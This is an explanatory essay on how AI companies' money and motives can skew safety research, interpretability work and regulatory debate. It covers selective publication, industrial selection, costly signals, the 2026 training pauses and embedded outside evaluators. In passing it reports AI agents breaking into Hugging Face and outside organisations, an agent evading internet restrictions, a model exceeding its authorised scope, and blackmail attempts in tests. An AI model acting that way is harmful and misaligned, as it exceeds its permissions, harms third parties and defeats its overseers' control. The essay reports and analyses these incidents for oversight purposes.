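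The accord can't be why the Trump administration opposed regulation, though, because Trump had rejected the need for regulation earlier that month, within hours of the industry leaders' call to slow down. If the accord delays regulation, it will more likely do so in Congress or the states, where a lobbyist could tell a committee that the companies have already agreed to outside audits. A legislator could test that argument by proposing a bill that required the same audits. Companies that meant what they signed would have little reason to object, unless the bill gave the auditors powers that the accord doesn't.

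## How can company money bend research when the researchers are honest?

A company can have good reasons to fund research and still distort what lawmakers learn from it. Suppose everyone who studies Halden's lie detector is honest and competent. Halden pays for research on whether its model lies, but not on whether lonely customers come to depend on it. It gives grants to a professor whose tests tend to make lie detectors look good, but not to her colleague, whose tests are harder. It also lets the professor examine the model's internals and refuses her colleague. When the detector works on an old model and fails on a new one, Halden publishes only the success. Its press office announces that AI can no longer hide its lies, although the professor reported only that the detector caught seven of ten planted lies in a small model.

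Halden chose the questions and the researchers, withheld a result, controlled access and framed a finding. Checking the professor's honesty would uncover none of this. These problems also need different remedies. Publishing her data would expose the press office's exaggeration, but it wouldn't reveal the failed test or pay for the missing research on dependence.

### Funding scientists who already agree

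*Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) describes a case in which drug companies influenced research without needing to change any scientist's mind, although people who worry about industry money usually suspect that it changes what scientists conclude.

Around 1980, cardiologists disagreed about how to test drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. Most heart attacks began with an irregular heartbeat, so suppressing it seemed likely to save lives. Bernard Lown of Harvard, who had proposed this theory, warned that the drugs might kill some patients, and his group wanted trials that counted deaths, which would take years. Two other cardiologists, Morganroth and Winkle, preferred to measure whether the irregular beats stopped, which took days or weeks. The drug companies funded Morganroth and Winkle. When Winkle found signs of deadly side effects and began testing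 more strictly, the companies cancelled his contracts.

Morganroth held the same views before and after he took the money. But the money let researchers who shared those views publish many papers, write textbooks and advise the drug regulator, and their quick test became standard even among scientists without industry funding. In 1989 a large trial that counted deaths found that the drugs made patients more likely to die. By then the drugs had probably killed tens of thousands of people, and perhaps hundreds of thousands.

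To find out whether selection alone could mislead a whole field, Holman and Bruner simulated a community of 20 scientists whom money cannot influence. The scientists are comparing a drug with no treatment. Patients do well 50 per cent of the time without the drug and 45 per cent of the time with it, but the scientists don't know this. Each round of the simulation works as follows:

1. Each scientist runs between 50 and 100 trials of whichever option she currently thinks is better.
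2. Her method affects what she counts as a success, so the drug may look better or worse to her than it really is.
3. She revises her beliefs using her own results and those of the scientists she is in touch with.
4. The company pays for extra trials, 20 or 100 a round in the main simulations, by any scientist whose method makes the drug look better than it is by more than three percentage points.
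5. Occasionally a scientist leaves, and a newcomer copies the method of one who remains. The more trials a scientist runs, the more likely the newcomer is to copy her.

Funded scientists therefore produce more of the evidence that everyone else sees and train more of the next generation. Suppose five of the 20 scientists use a method that makes the drug look better than it is, and everybody runs 75 trials a round. A newcomer then has a 25 per cent chance of learning that method. If the company pays those five for another 100 trials each, they run 875 of the community's 2,000 trials, and the chance rises to about 44 per cent. Newcomers who learn the method can then get the company's money too.

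In the simulations, even a little funding made the community less likely to settle on the better option, and more funding lowered the chance further. When all the scientists used the same method, the company had nobody to select and the effect disappeared. Selection is therefore most dangerous in fields where experts disagree about how to measure success.

Adding public money can make the problem worse. Suppose a public agency funds anyone who runs more than 75 trials a round. A scientist who runs 60 trials on her own and 20 more with company money qualifies, while a colleague who runs 70 without company money does not. In the simulations, the scientific community became less accurate when the agency rewarded productivity this way, and more accurate when the agency ignored company-funded trials in choosing whom to support.

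The model shows that selection could be enough to mislead a field, but not that this usually happens. Unlike real cardiologists, the scientists in the model never argue about whose method is better. The cardiologists eventually ran the trial that settled the matter, with several industry-funded researchers in leading roles.

### Passing on only the convenient studies

A company can also leave the scientists alone and choose which of their results to show lawmakers. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) models this strategy. In the model, scientists test whether a new option is better than a familiar one, which it is. Policymakers run no experiments. They start out sceptical of the new option and listen to some of the scientists. A propagandist sees every result and sends the policymakers only those that make the new option look worse.

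Suppose the committee in Halden's home state wants to know whether outside testers are better than Halden's own, who find a planted fault half the time. Outside testers find it 55 per cent of the time, but the committee knows only that the figure is either 55 or 45 per cent. Ten university groups each run ten trials, and the outside testers find the fault in 8, 7, 7, 6, 6, 5, 5, 4, 4 and 3 of them. All ten studies are sound. The low scores are bad luck, which is common in small studies. With a true rate of 55 per cent, about 26 per cent of ten-trial studies will have fewer than five successes.

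A success is 55/45, or 11/9, times as probable if the true rate is 55 per cent as it is if the rate is 45. A failure is 9/11 times as probable. The committee's chair should therefore revise her odds that outside testing is better like this:

new odds = old odds × (11/9)^(successes − failures)

If she begins undecided, at odds of one to one, her conclusion depends on which studies she sees.

| Studies the chair sees | Successes | Failures | Probability she gives to outside testing being better |
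|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 55 | 45 | 88% |
| A mixed three (7, 6 and 4) | 17 | 13 | 69% |
| The three that Halden's lobbyist sends (4, 4 and 3) | 11 | 19 | 17% |

The lobbyist sent her three genuine studies, and she did the arithmetic correctly. Her only mistake was to treat the studies as a fair sample, which left her fairly confident of something false.

Policymakers in the model also heard from some scientists directly, and they did better when they consulted more of them. Even so, in many of the simulations the scientists reached the truth while the policymakers became nearly certain of the opposite. Larger studies were a good defence because they seldom give the wrong answer by chance. If each university group in the example ran 1,000 trials instead of ten, fewer than one study in a thousand would make outside testing look worse than Halden's own. If policymakers kept listening to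 the same number of scientists, having more scientists could make things worse, because the propagandist had more results to choose from.

Weatherall and colleagues also considered a company that runs its own honest studies and publishes only the convenient ones. The company does best when each study is as small as possible. With enough money for 1,000 trials, it could run 1,000 studies of one trial each and publish only those with convenient results. Reporters can unintentionally cause a milder version of the problem. In the model, policymakers accepted the truth more slowly when a journalist always presented one study from each side.

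A lobbyist probably has less power in reality than in the model, because the model's policymakers never ask how he chose his studies. An experienced legislator would ask, and if she learned that he had picked the worst three of ten, she would give them much less weight.

### How large is the effect in medicine?

Medicine has the best measurements, because reports of clinical trials usually name the sponsor. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, combined 75 papers. Those papers compared more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

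Industry-sponsored trials of drugs and devices were 1.27 times as likely as independent trials to find that the product worked. If half of independent trials reported success, about 64 per cent of sponsored ones would. Sponsored trials were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. Their conclusions matched their results less often than in independent trials, which suggests that some of the bias came from how the results were described.

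The sponsored trials did about as well as the others on most standard checks of method, and better on blinding, which means keeping patients or doctors from knowing who receives which treatment. Cochrane concluded that the checks could not explain the bias. A trial that passes every check can still favor the sponsor, for instance by comparing its new drug with too weak a dose of an old one. Part of the gap may also be innocent, since companies may be good at guessing which of their drugs will work before they pay for a trial. Cochrane rated the evidence about results as moderate in quality and the evidence about conclusions as low.

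If AI research is similar, a legislator can't rule out bias by having an expert confirm that each study is sound. She would also need to know which studies the company decided not to run or publish.

### How far does the comparison with tobacco go?

The tobacco industry used several of these methods deliberately. In December 1953, with evidence mounting that smoking caused cancer, the heads of six American tobacco companies agreed to respond with research of their own. The council they set up boasted in 1986 that it had spent more than $130 million on independent science, which had produced nearly 2,600 papers. Abdalla and Abdalla (2021), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, accept that much of this work was good. But most of the money went to research unrelated to tobacco's health effects. Lawyers often decided what to fund, and they turned down proposals that acknowledged that smoking was dangerous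 but paid for research on whether keeping pet birds caused lung cancer. In a 1990 trial in Mississippi, the defence showed jurors a list of the universities and medical schools that the council had supported.

Abdalla and Abdalla argue that technology companies' money could distort AI research in similar ways. They examined the funding of computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. Of the 149 whose funding they could establish, 77 (52 per cent) had received money directly from a large technology company. Among those who had published on the ethics or fairness of AI, 19 out of 33 (58 per cent) had.

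In the same data, 48 of the 83 professors working on AI of any kind had received such money. That is 58 per cent, the same as the second percentage, so the companies seem to have funded AI researchers in general rather than sought out their likely critics. They would do this anyway to find ideas and recruits. The data don't cover the 118 professors whose funding wasn't public.

Abdalla and Abdalla qualify their comparison of technology companies with tobacco companies. They don't claim that technology companies intend to influence academics, because historians know what the tobacco companies intended only from documents that came out in litigation. They add that most people think technology companies have done more good than harm, and that an algorithm's harm is harder to identify than a death from lung cancer.

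The tobacco case differs in two other ways that matter for the delay claim. Tobacco companies had internal research linking smoking to disease while they told the public that the question was open. The equivalent here would be a memo showing that a company knew its interpretability research couldn't work while it promised lawmakers that it would. Tobacco money also paid for doubt about a danger, whereas AI companies' safety researchers often publicise dangers. Critics can use the tobacco record to decide what to look for, but it isn't evidence that AI companies have done the same.

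### What technology companies have done with data and results

Outsiders can't study technology companies' products properly without the companies' help, an advantage that tobacco companies lacked. A university could buy cigarettes and test them on mice, but it can't see what a social network shows its users. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) collects examples of how companies have used their control over access, mostly from Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram.

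In one data-sharing programme, academics waited almost two years for data from Facebook. After they had written several papers, it emerged that the data left out nearly half of the users whose political preferences were known. There is no sign that Meta did this on purpose, but the academics had no independent way to check the data. In a later collaboration on the 2020 US election, Meta introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content during the research, and the researchers didn't disclose this when they published. Their results may therefore not reflect how the platform normally works.

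Bak-Coleman and colleagues also describe how the choice of statistical standard can affect what counts as a finding. Researchers usually report a p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a result at least as strong as theirs. In a study of Facebook's benefits for well-being, Meta accepted p-values up to 0.1. In the election research, people who stayed off the platform were 2.6 per cent less likely to vote for Trump, with a p-value of 0.015. After a correction for testing many outcomes at once, the p-value rose to 0.076, and the researchers treated the result as not significant. The correction is good practice, but under the 0.1 threshold used for benefits, the same result would have counted as evidence that the platform affects votes.

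These are examples chosen by critics, so they don't show how common such problems are. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, tried to measure this in 295 articles from leading journals. In 49 per cent of the articles, at least one author had a recent tie to Meta, X, Google or Microsoft that the journal's rules should have required them to disclose, but only 20 per cent of the articles revealed a tie. A tenth of the authors accounted for 79 per cent of company support, measured in years of funding or collaboration. Authors with ties were more common in research on why users share misinformation and less common in research on how platforms work.

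Industrial selection would produce roughly this pattern, but so could other causes. A tie could be as slight as co-writing a paper with a company employee, and companies may prefer to work with prominent scientists. The researchers say they can't prove that company money caused the difference in topics.

### What do AI companies study, and what do they publish?

Grants are probably not the main way companies influence AI research. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) reports that large technology companies directly funded about 10 per cent of papers at leading AI conferences, and that public and non-profit bodies provided most of the support. But that figure leaves out the companies' own researchers, who have more influence on AI than industry scientists have in most fields.

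To see what those employees work on, Ilan Strauss and his co-authors compared safety and reliability papers from five companies and six American universities. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* covers 1,178 such papers published between January 2020 and March 2025, 383 from the companies and 795 from the universities. A language model sorted them by topic. The companies concentrated on training models to behave well and testing them before release, while the universities did much more of the research on ethics and bias.

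Strauss and his co-authors also searched all the generative AI papers from these institutions for words suggesting problems that arise once a product is in use, such as misinformation or medical errors. Only 4 per cent of the companies' papers covered any of these problems. Strauss's team blames the gap on commercial incentives and a philosophy that puts remote catastrophes ahead of present harms.

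Only 6 per cent of university papers covered those areas, and professors don't have a product to protect, which weakens the explanation based on incentives. Some individual topics fit that explanation better. After dividing credit among co-authors, the companies had 8 papers on misinformation and the universities 53, a wider gap than you would expect from the universities publishing just over twice as many papers overall. On accuracy, which customers care about, the companies had 24 and the universities 28. The companies also devoted a slightly larger share of their research to safety and reliability, 16 per cent against the universities' 12. So they don't seem to neglect safety in general, but they may prefer safety research that also improves the product.

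You can't tell from a count of published papers what research a company has withheld. Google DeepMind published far fewer generative AI papers in 2024 than in 2023, and *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* mentions news reports that the company may have been holding work back to protect its competitive position. DeepMind was also changing from a pure research laboratory into the maker of Google's Gemini models, which would leave less time for papers. Output fell at Microsoft and several of the universities too, so part of the decline may come from how the database records papers.

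The evidence is clearer that Google has tried to influence particular papers. Abdalla and Abdalla cite leaked documents in which the company told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" and required them to consult its policy and public relations teams about research on certain topics. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, lost her job in 2020 after refusing to retract a paper on problems with large language models. She says Google fired her, while Google says it accepted her resignation.

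Neither case involved interpretability, and interpretability teams have published results that their employers might have preferred to keep quiet, such as DeepMind's results on sparse autoencoders. Those papers show that the companies publish some unwelcome results, but not what share. One way to find out would be a public register in which teams list each experiment before they run it, as drug companies must for many clinical trials.

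Readers may also not know that a paper's authors have ties to companies. The article on evidence and AI policy by Rishi Bommasani and 16 others listed its authors' university affiliations. Casper and colleagues found that five of the 17 also had ties to companies that regulation might affect. One was Meta's vice president of AI research, and others had co-founded firms such as Databricks and World Labs. A note added to the article in October 2024 disclosed that several authors had unlisted affiliations, but didn't name the authors or the companies.

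Casper and colleagues call the ties "conveniently hidden", which suggests intent that they don't demonstrate. Well-known founders can hardly hide their companies, and Bak-Coleman and colleagues think most researchers who fail to disclose such ties don't consider them relevant. But a legislative aide reading a policy article shouldn't have to look up 17 people, and the article could have named the companies in one more sentence.

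### Which questions do interpretability teams leave alone?

Strauss and his co-authors counted interpretability as a single topic, so their figures don't show what company teams look for inside their models. In its best-known studies, Anthropic has looked for hidden objectives, signs that models recognize when they are being tested, and the thoughts behind attempted blackmail. A company that wanted to avoid all bad news would not have chosen these subjects. But they mostly concern what more capable models might do in future, rather than how today's products affect their users.

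Researchers could use the same methods to look for stored song lyrics, a private person's medical history or a tendency to keep lonely users talking. Finding any of these could help someone sue. After the Munich judgment on song lyrics, a company that found a song stored in its own model might be producing evidence against itself. Its lawyers might well advise against looking, as Meta's lawyers allegedly advised the company's researchers not to collect sensitive data about children using its virtual reality headsets.

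The available counts are consistent with this suspicion but don't confirm it. Strauss and his co-authors found about two company papers on copyright and six on behaviour such as flattery and persuasion. Universities published only three on copyright and 16 on behaviour, so fear of lawsuits can't be the whole explanation. The search relied on words in titles and abstracts, so it would have missed a paper on memorised text that didn't mention copyright there.

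Interpretability also meets the conditions for industrial selection. Researchers disagree about which methods work and how to measure success, and a few companies can give the people they favour far more computing power than a university can. A doctoral student who wants a job at one of those companies has good reason to learn the methods its team uses. Sparse autoencoders may have spread partly in this way after Anthropic and Google DeepMind invested in them. But DeepMind cut back its work on sparse autoencoders after disappointing results, whereas the company in Holman and Bruner's model never stops funding a method that makes its product look good.

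Selective sharing may be the greater danger, because many interpretability studies are small. In Anthropic's audit, four teams looked for a fault planted in one model. A lobbyist who wanted to claim that the black box problem was solved could send a committee that audit and leave out DeepMind's results. Another who wanted to call the science too young for a law could send DeepMind's results and leave out the audit, and both would be quoting honest work.

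### Can outsiders check the results?

Anyone can download an open-weight model and test a published method on it, which is more than outsiders could do with Facebook. Peter Hase and his colleagues did this to test the link between locating facts and editing them. Neel Nanda also did this when he replicated the J-lens, but he works for a competitor of Anthropic, so he isn't independent of the industry.

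Such checks don't confirm a company's claims about its own closed model. They also can't show whether the company tried the method on ten problems and wrote about only the three where it succeeded. Registering a study in advance doesn't fully solve this problem. Bak-Coleman and colleagues warn that a company can look at its data privately and then register an analysis it already knows will turn out well.

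An independent group could avoid this problem by running a blind test on open models with planted faults and publishing every team's score. No company could then drop its failures or choose problems that suited its tools. The test would also help to check Anthropic's 2027 goal.

Somebody would have to pay for this, and Holman and Bruner's simulations suggest that a public funder should choose carefully whom it supports. If DARPA gave its interpretability grants to the teams with the most publications, it would favour those that companies had already helped. Ignoring company-funded work would avoid that bias, but it could exclude many of the people who know most about large models. DARPA could instead reserve part of the money for replications by groups that take no funding from AI companies.

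## How much should a motive count when judging a safety claim?

Suppose Halden's chief executive admits in court that she funded the lie detector to keep the legislature from acting. The detector may still work, and engineers can test it by planting lies in a model and counting how many the detector catches. That count doesn't depend on why she paid for the detector.

The genetic fallacy is accepting or rejecting a claim merely because of where it came from. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of the ring structure of benzene while dozing by a fire, when he pictured a snake seizing its own tail. A daydream is no reason to believe a theory in chemistry, but other chemists confirmed this one by experiment.

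A related mistake, the circumstantial ad hominem, is to dismiss an argument because the person making it stands to gain. Dan Hendrycks may benefit if funders give up on mechanistic interpretability, because he helped develop a rival to it. But pointing this out doesn't answer his argument that a short explanation of an enormous model must leave out the unusual cases. Similarly, David Sacks's accusation that Anthropic spreads fear to win favourable rules has no bearing on whether the dangers are real.

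The logician Douglas Walton, who wrote several books on such arguments, thought they were sometimes reasonable. Showing that a speaker is biased can justify giving their word less weight, but not declaring their conclusion false. A legislator can judge for herself Amodei's argument that a law mandating a scan would be premature because nobody can say what it should require. But she has to take Anthropic's word for how often Claude attempted blackmail in the company's own tests.

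### When does a motive matter?

A motive matters most when nobody else can check a claim. OpenAI was defending itself against a complaint when it gave Canada's privacy regulators uncorroborated figures on how well its models withheld private details, so the regulators had good reason to be cautious.

A motive also matters when a company can choose which of its honest results to release. The reader then has to guess what is missing, and the company's interests are a reasonable guide.

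A motive also helps predict what a company will do next, which no experiment can settle in advance. If Halden promises to run its lie detector on every new model because hospitals won't buy a model without it, it will probably keep the promise as long as the hospitals care. If Halden made the promise only to get the testing bill dropped, the committee should expect the company to lose interest once the session ends.

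A company's motive is nearly irrelevant to whether a result is true once the result has been independently replicated. Anthropic may have developed the J-lens to make Claude safer, to sell it to banks or to impress senators. Neel Nanda's replication showed that the lens works on another company's model, and as a competitor's employee he had no obvious reason to flatter Anthropic. But outsiders can replicate only the results a company publishes, and replication doesn't show how the company will use them.

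People who suspect a company's motives often accuse it of safety-washing. *Beware safety-washing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines this as misleading people into thinking that a product is safe, or that a company makes safety a high priority, when that isn't true. One reader replied that anyone can expose greenwashing by measuring a company's carbon emissions, but nobody knows the correct approach to AI safety. The reader feared that people would use the word as a "bludgeon" against anyone whose approach they disliked. The post's author agreed that this was a good point. Critics can avoid the problem by saying which statement was misleading and what the facts were, which doesn't require knowing anyone's motive.

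### Weighing four pieces of evidence

Sometimes the motive is itself the thing in dispute, as it is when critics say that companies fund interpretability in order to delay rules. Bayes' rule, which the committee's chair used to judge outside testing, can be applied here too:

new odds = old odds × P(evidence if delay is the main motive) / P(evidence if safety or the product is)

The fraction, called the likelihood ratio, is the probability of the evidence if one explanation is true divided by its probability if the rival explanation is true. A ratio above 1 supports the delay explanation, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of 1 does neither.

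Suppose a legislative aide thinks Halden is as likely to be funding its laboratory mainly to delay rules as mainly for safety or product reasons. She then learns four things about the company. The percentages are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for any real company.

| What Halden does | Probability if mainly for delay | Probability if mainly for safety or product | Likelihood ratio | Aide's probability of delay afterwards |
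|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funds a large laboratory | 45% | 50% | 0.9 | 47% |
| Publishes a study in which its detector fails | 30% | 60% | 0.5 | 31% |
| Tells a committee that the science is too immature for a bill | 80% | 40% | 2 | 47% |
| Accepts a binding duty to let outsiders test its models | 10% | 40% | 0.25 | 18% |

The funding barely changes her view. Halden pays for the research under both explanations, so the fact that it does has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1. She can learn something only from the size of the laboratory. A company that just wanted something to mention at hearings could manage with a small one, though it might think a large one more impressive. Critics and admirers who cite the millions a company spends have therefore learned very little about its motive.

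Publishing a failure is evidence against a motive to delay regulation, because a company trying to reassure lawmakers would rather keep it quiet. But a failure also supports the "not ready" argument, so a company that wanted to delay a bill might be happy to publish one, which is why the ratio isn't lower. Citing immature science is evidence for a motive to delay, but sincere companies do this too, since the science often is immature. With these numbers, the two pieces of evidence cancel out.

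The binding duty has the largest effect because a company that wanted to avoid rules would be accepting what it was paying to prevent. The aide's conclusion still depends on her starting odds. A colleague who started at four to one in favour of delay would finish at 47 per cent, and one who started at four to one against would finish at about 5 per cent.

A real company's support for a rule is rarely as clear as Halden's. In June 2026, according to The Decoder, Amodei called for compulsory testing by qualified outsiders and for a government agency that could block or withdraw a model that posed an unacceptable risk. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. This proposal goes much further than the disclosure law he wanted in 2025. But asking for a law is easier than obeying one, and Amodei could expect the Trump administration to resist.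 The aide should therefore use a ratio closer to 1 than she would for a company that had accepted a duty already in force.

She should also consider explanations that the table leaves out. One is regulatory capture: Halden might fund its laboratory mainly to obtain rules that its competitors can't afford to follow. If 60 per cent of companies with that motive would accept the duty, acceptance is 1.5 times as likely under capture as under safety or product reasons. Halden's acceptance, which made her doubt the delay claim, should therefore make her slightly more suspicious of capture.

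### Evidence that overlaps, and motives that mix

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if each piece of evidence is independent of the others once the motive is known. Halden's failed study and its testimony about immature science are not independent, because a company whose detector has just failed has a better reason to tell a committee that detectors don't work. Suppose that, after such a failure, 90 per cent of delaying companies and 60 per cent of other companies would say so. The ratio for the testimony then falls from 2 to 1.5, and the aide's final probability of delay falls from 18 to 14 per cent.

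Counting repeated evidence more than once causes a larger error. If Halden's lobbyist uses the same talking points in a letter, a speech and a newspaper article, a critic who counts them separately multiplies the odds by eight. The three are one piece of evidence, so the odds should only double.

Saying that a company funds research "mainly" for one reason also leaves out how much its other reasons matter. Suppose Halden's engineers would have spent $7 million a year on the laboratory for their own purposes, and the chief executive adds $3 million after her lobbyist tells her that legislators enjoy visiting it. Halden funds the laboratory mainly to improve its product, but it spends the last $3 million for political reasons. If the legislature lost interest in AI, the laboratory would shrink but not close. People in the company may also have different motives. The researchers may want to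 understand models, the lobbyist may want to defeat the bill, and the chief executive may want both. In such a company, it is more useful to ask which decisions would have been different without the political benefit than to look for a single true motive.

### What would a pretender refuse to pay for?

The binding duty moved the aide because it was expensive. Economists call this a costly signal, an action that is evidence of a motive because someone without that motive would find it too expensive. The cost has to fall in a particular range. Let C be what the action costs the company, B what the company gains from it in reputation, sales or avoided legal trouble, and S the extra value that a sincere company places on preventing harm. A pretender acts only if B is greater than C, whereas a sincere company acts if B + S is greater than C. The action therefore distinguishes them only when:

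B < C < B + S

Suppose a two-week pause in training would cost Halden $30 million and earn it $20 million worth of goodwill. If Halden only pretended to care about preventing harm, it would keep training, but it would pause if it valued the prevented harm at $25 million. Now suppose that the state's attorney general is about to sue, and that pausing would reduce the expected penalty by $40 million. Halden would then pause in either case, so we couldn't infer its motives from the pause. The prospect of a new law has the same effect, because a company that hopes to avert the law counts averting it as a benefit of pausing.

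Anthropic's 2023 pledge to pause training if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards was weak evidence of what it would do. A pause would have been expensive, but the pledge committed Anthropic to little because the company could rewrite the policy at any time. It dropped the pledge from version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

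Removing the pledge somewhat damaged Anthropic's reputation for caution. The company may have done so to protect its revenue, because it thought that pausing alone would let less careful companies take the lead, or because it preferred to withdraw a promise it no longer expected to keep. Any of these motives would have led to the same decision. None fits the delay claim especially well, because a company that used voluntary promises to make laws look unnecessary would have wanted to keep its most impressive one, at least until it had to act on it. But the decision is good evidence about Anthropic's future conduct. A legislator who is offered a voluntary pause in place of a law should expect the company to abandon it if keeping it becomes too great a burden.

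### The pauses of 2026

Several companies did hold something back later that year. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model trained for long tasks failed in ways the company's existing tests had missed, and that OpenAI suspended internal access to it. OpenAI described its August pauses in *Path to Astra*, and Anthropic described its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The Associated Press reported OpenAI's September pause, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved a release.

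| Date in 2026 | What the company did | Likely cost | Why a company indifferent to safety might do the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI suspended internal access to a long-running model | Some research time | Staff couldn't rely on the model |
| August | OpenAI paused training aimed at deployment for two weeks and held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August | Weeks of delay to new models | Its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July |
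| August | Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks and halted external cybersecurity tests | Weeks of delay to some training | Claude models had broken into outside organisations during tests |
| September | OpenAI paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | A delay with no fixed end | An agent had evaded its internet restrictions |
| September | OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Sales of a new product | The model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope, which customers would dislike |

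The companies haven't published what the pauses cost, and their existing products stayed on sale. Most of the pauses followed incidents that could have led to lawsuits or new laws. A company with no interest in safety would probably also pause training after its agents broke into someone else's computers, to reduce its legal risk. The shelved release is better evidence, because OpenAI gave up revenue and no regulator is known to have ordered it to. But the company could have been protecting its customers, its reputation or the public.

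The pauses are also weak evidence of why these companies fund interpretability. As far as is publicly known, the companies paused because of what the models did, not because of anything researchers found inside them. A company can sincerely want to stop dangerous agents and still use its interpretability research for political ends.

### Letting outsiders in

In September 2026 Amodei and Sam Altman offered to let outside researchers, known as embedded evaluators, work inside their companies, which could turn out to be a bigger sacrifice. Altman promised them "employee-like access", according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Amodei said the evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed days later that they should have "editorial independence".

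If the companies keep these promises, that would be strong evidence that their main aim is not to delay regulation. A company with that aim would have good reason to keep out evaluators who read training records and talk to staff, because they may find evidence for a lawsuit or a new law. In November 2026, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, published an assessment of how Anthropic uses AI to speed up its own model development, and NPR reports that some people in the field have already responded by calling for new regulation.

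The strength of the signal depends on who decides what the evaluators publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two unnamed people who said that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and what they published, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose when it had made major redactions.

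The companies reasonably worry that an evaluator could take a trade secret to a competitor, and they discussed having their staff observe the evaluators at work. But a fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. For example, a new way of rewarding a model during training might be valuable to a competitor and also explain why the model deceives people.

A company can influence a report without any right to edit it, because evaluators who depend on an invitation have a reason to be polite even when everyone is honest. After the Hugging Face attack, METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, investigated at OpenAI for six days over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. OpenAI redacted non-public information from their report. The investigators said that nothing else important to their conclusions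 was missing, and they praised the access they eventually got. But they also said that they had worried about deterring developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this had affected how they drafted and edited the report.

Money can create the same problem. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is the consulting firm Accenture, through its AI business Faculty. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, in Tom's Guide, reports that Anthropic will pay for the work and that the two companies have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own funds.

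### What OpenAI agreed to

In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (16 November 2026), OpenAI named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Some of them published their terms, which outsiders can compare with Altman's promise.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project for which OpenAI covers computing costs but doesn't pay Transluce or its staff. OpenAI approves the staff and decides whether they get more access. Transluce controls its report, but OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The public might therefore never see the most important findings, such as those about a model that OpenAI shelved because it behaved badly. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report. Transluce says that its access is not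 comparable to an employee's.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, has six people at OpenAI for four months. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's statement that OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

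Critics pointed out that this falls far short of an employee's access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI has the final say over much of what the assessors investigate. The article discloses that the magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. The lawsuit matters little here because readers can check most of the article's account of the terms against what Transluce and Apollo published.

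Staff also have to feel free to talk to outside evaluators. In October OpenAI fired three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believed they were fired because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Even if OpenAI is right, employees who have heard the fired employees' account may tell evaluators less.

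By early December Apollo and OpenAI were arguing in public about the scope of Apollo's evaluation. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had interpreted it as covering only one part of a model's training. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, accused Meinke of misrepresenting the planned access. Chen said evaluators had the company's largest training run so far, along with transcripts, monitoring systems and contact with staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. Neither man named a request that OpenAI had refused, so outsiders can't tell who is right. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that researchers at Nightingale think the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

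Goodfire's part is the most relevant to interpretability and the least like an audit. Its researchers will analyse the inside of OpenAI's models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's staff find and fix faults, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Thezvi thinks this looks a lot like contract work. That makes it poor evidence of openness, but it suggests that OpenAI wants interpretability for its engineers, because a company that wanted the research only to reassure lawmakers would have little use for private debugging.

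OpenAI may have had less flattering reasons for the whole programme. California sued the company that same week, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* concluded that political pressure had forced the company to act. OpenAI said only that the assessments also supported its commitments under the White House accord. Altman had made his promise two months before the lawsuit, but after the Hugging Face attack had alarmed the public, so B in the inequality was already large.

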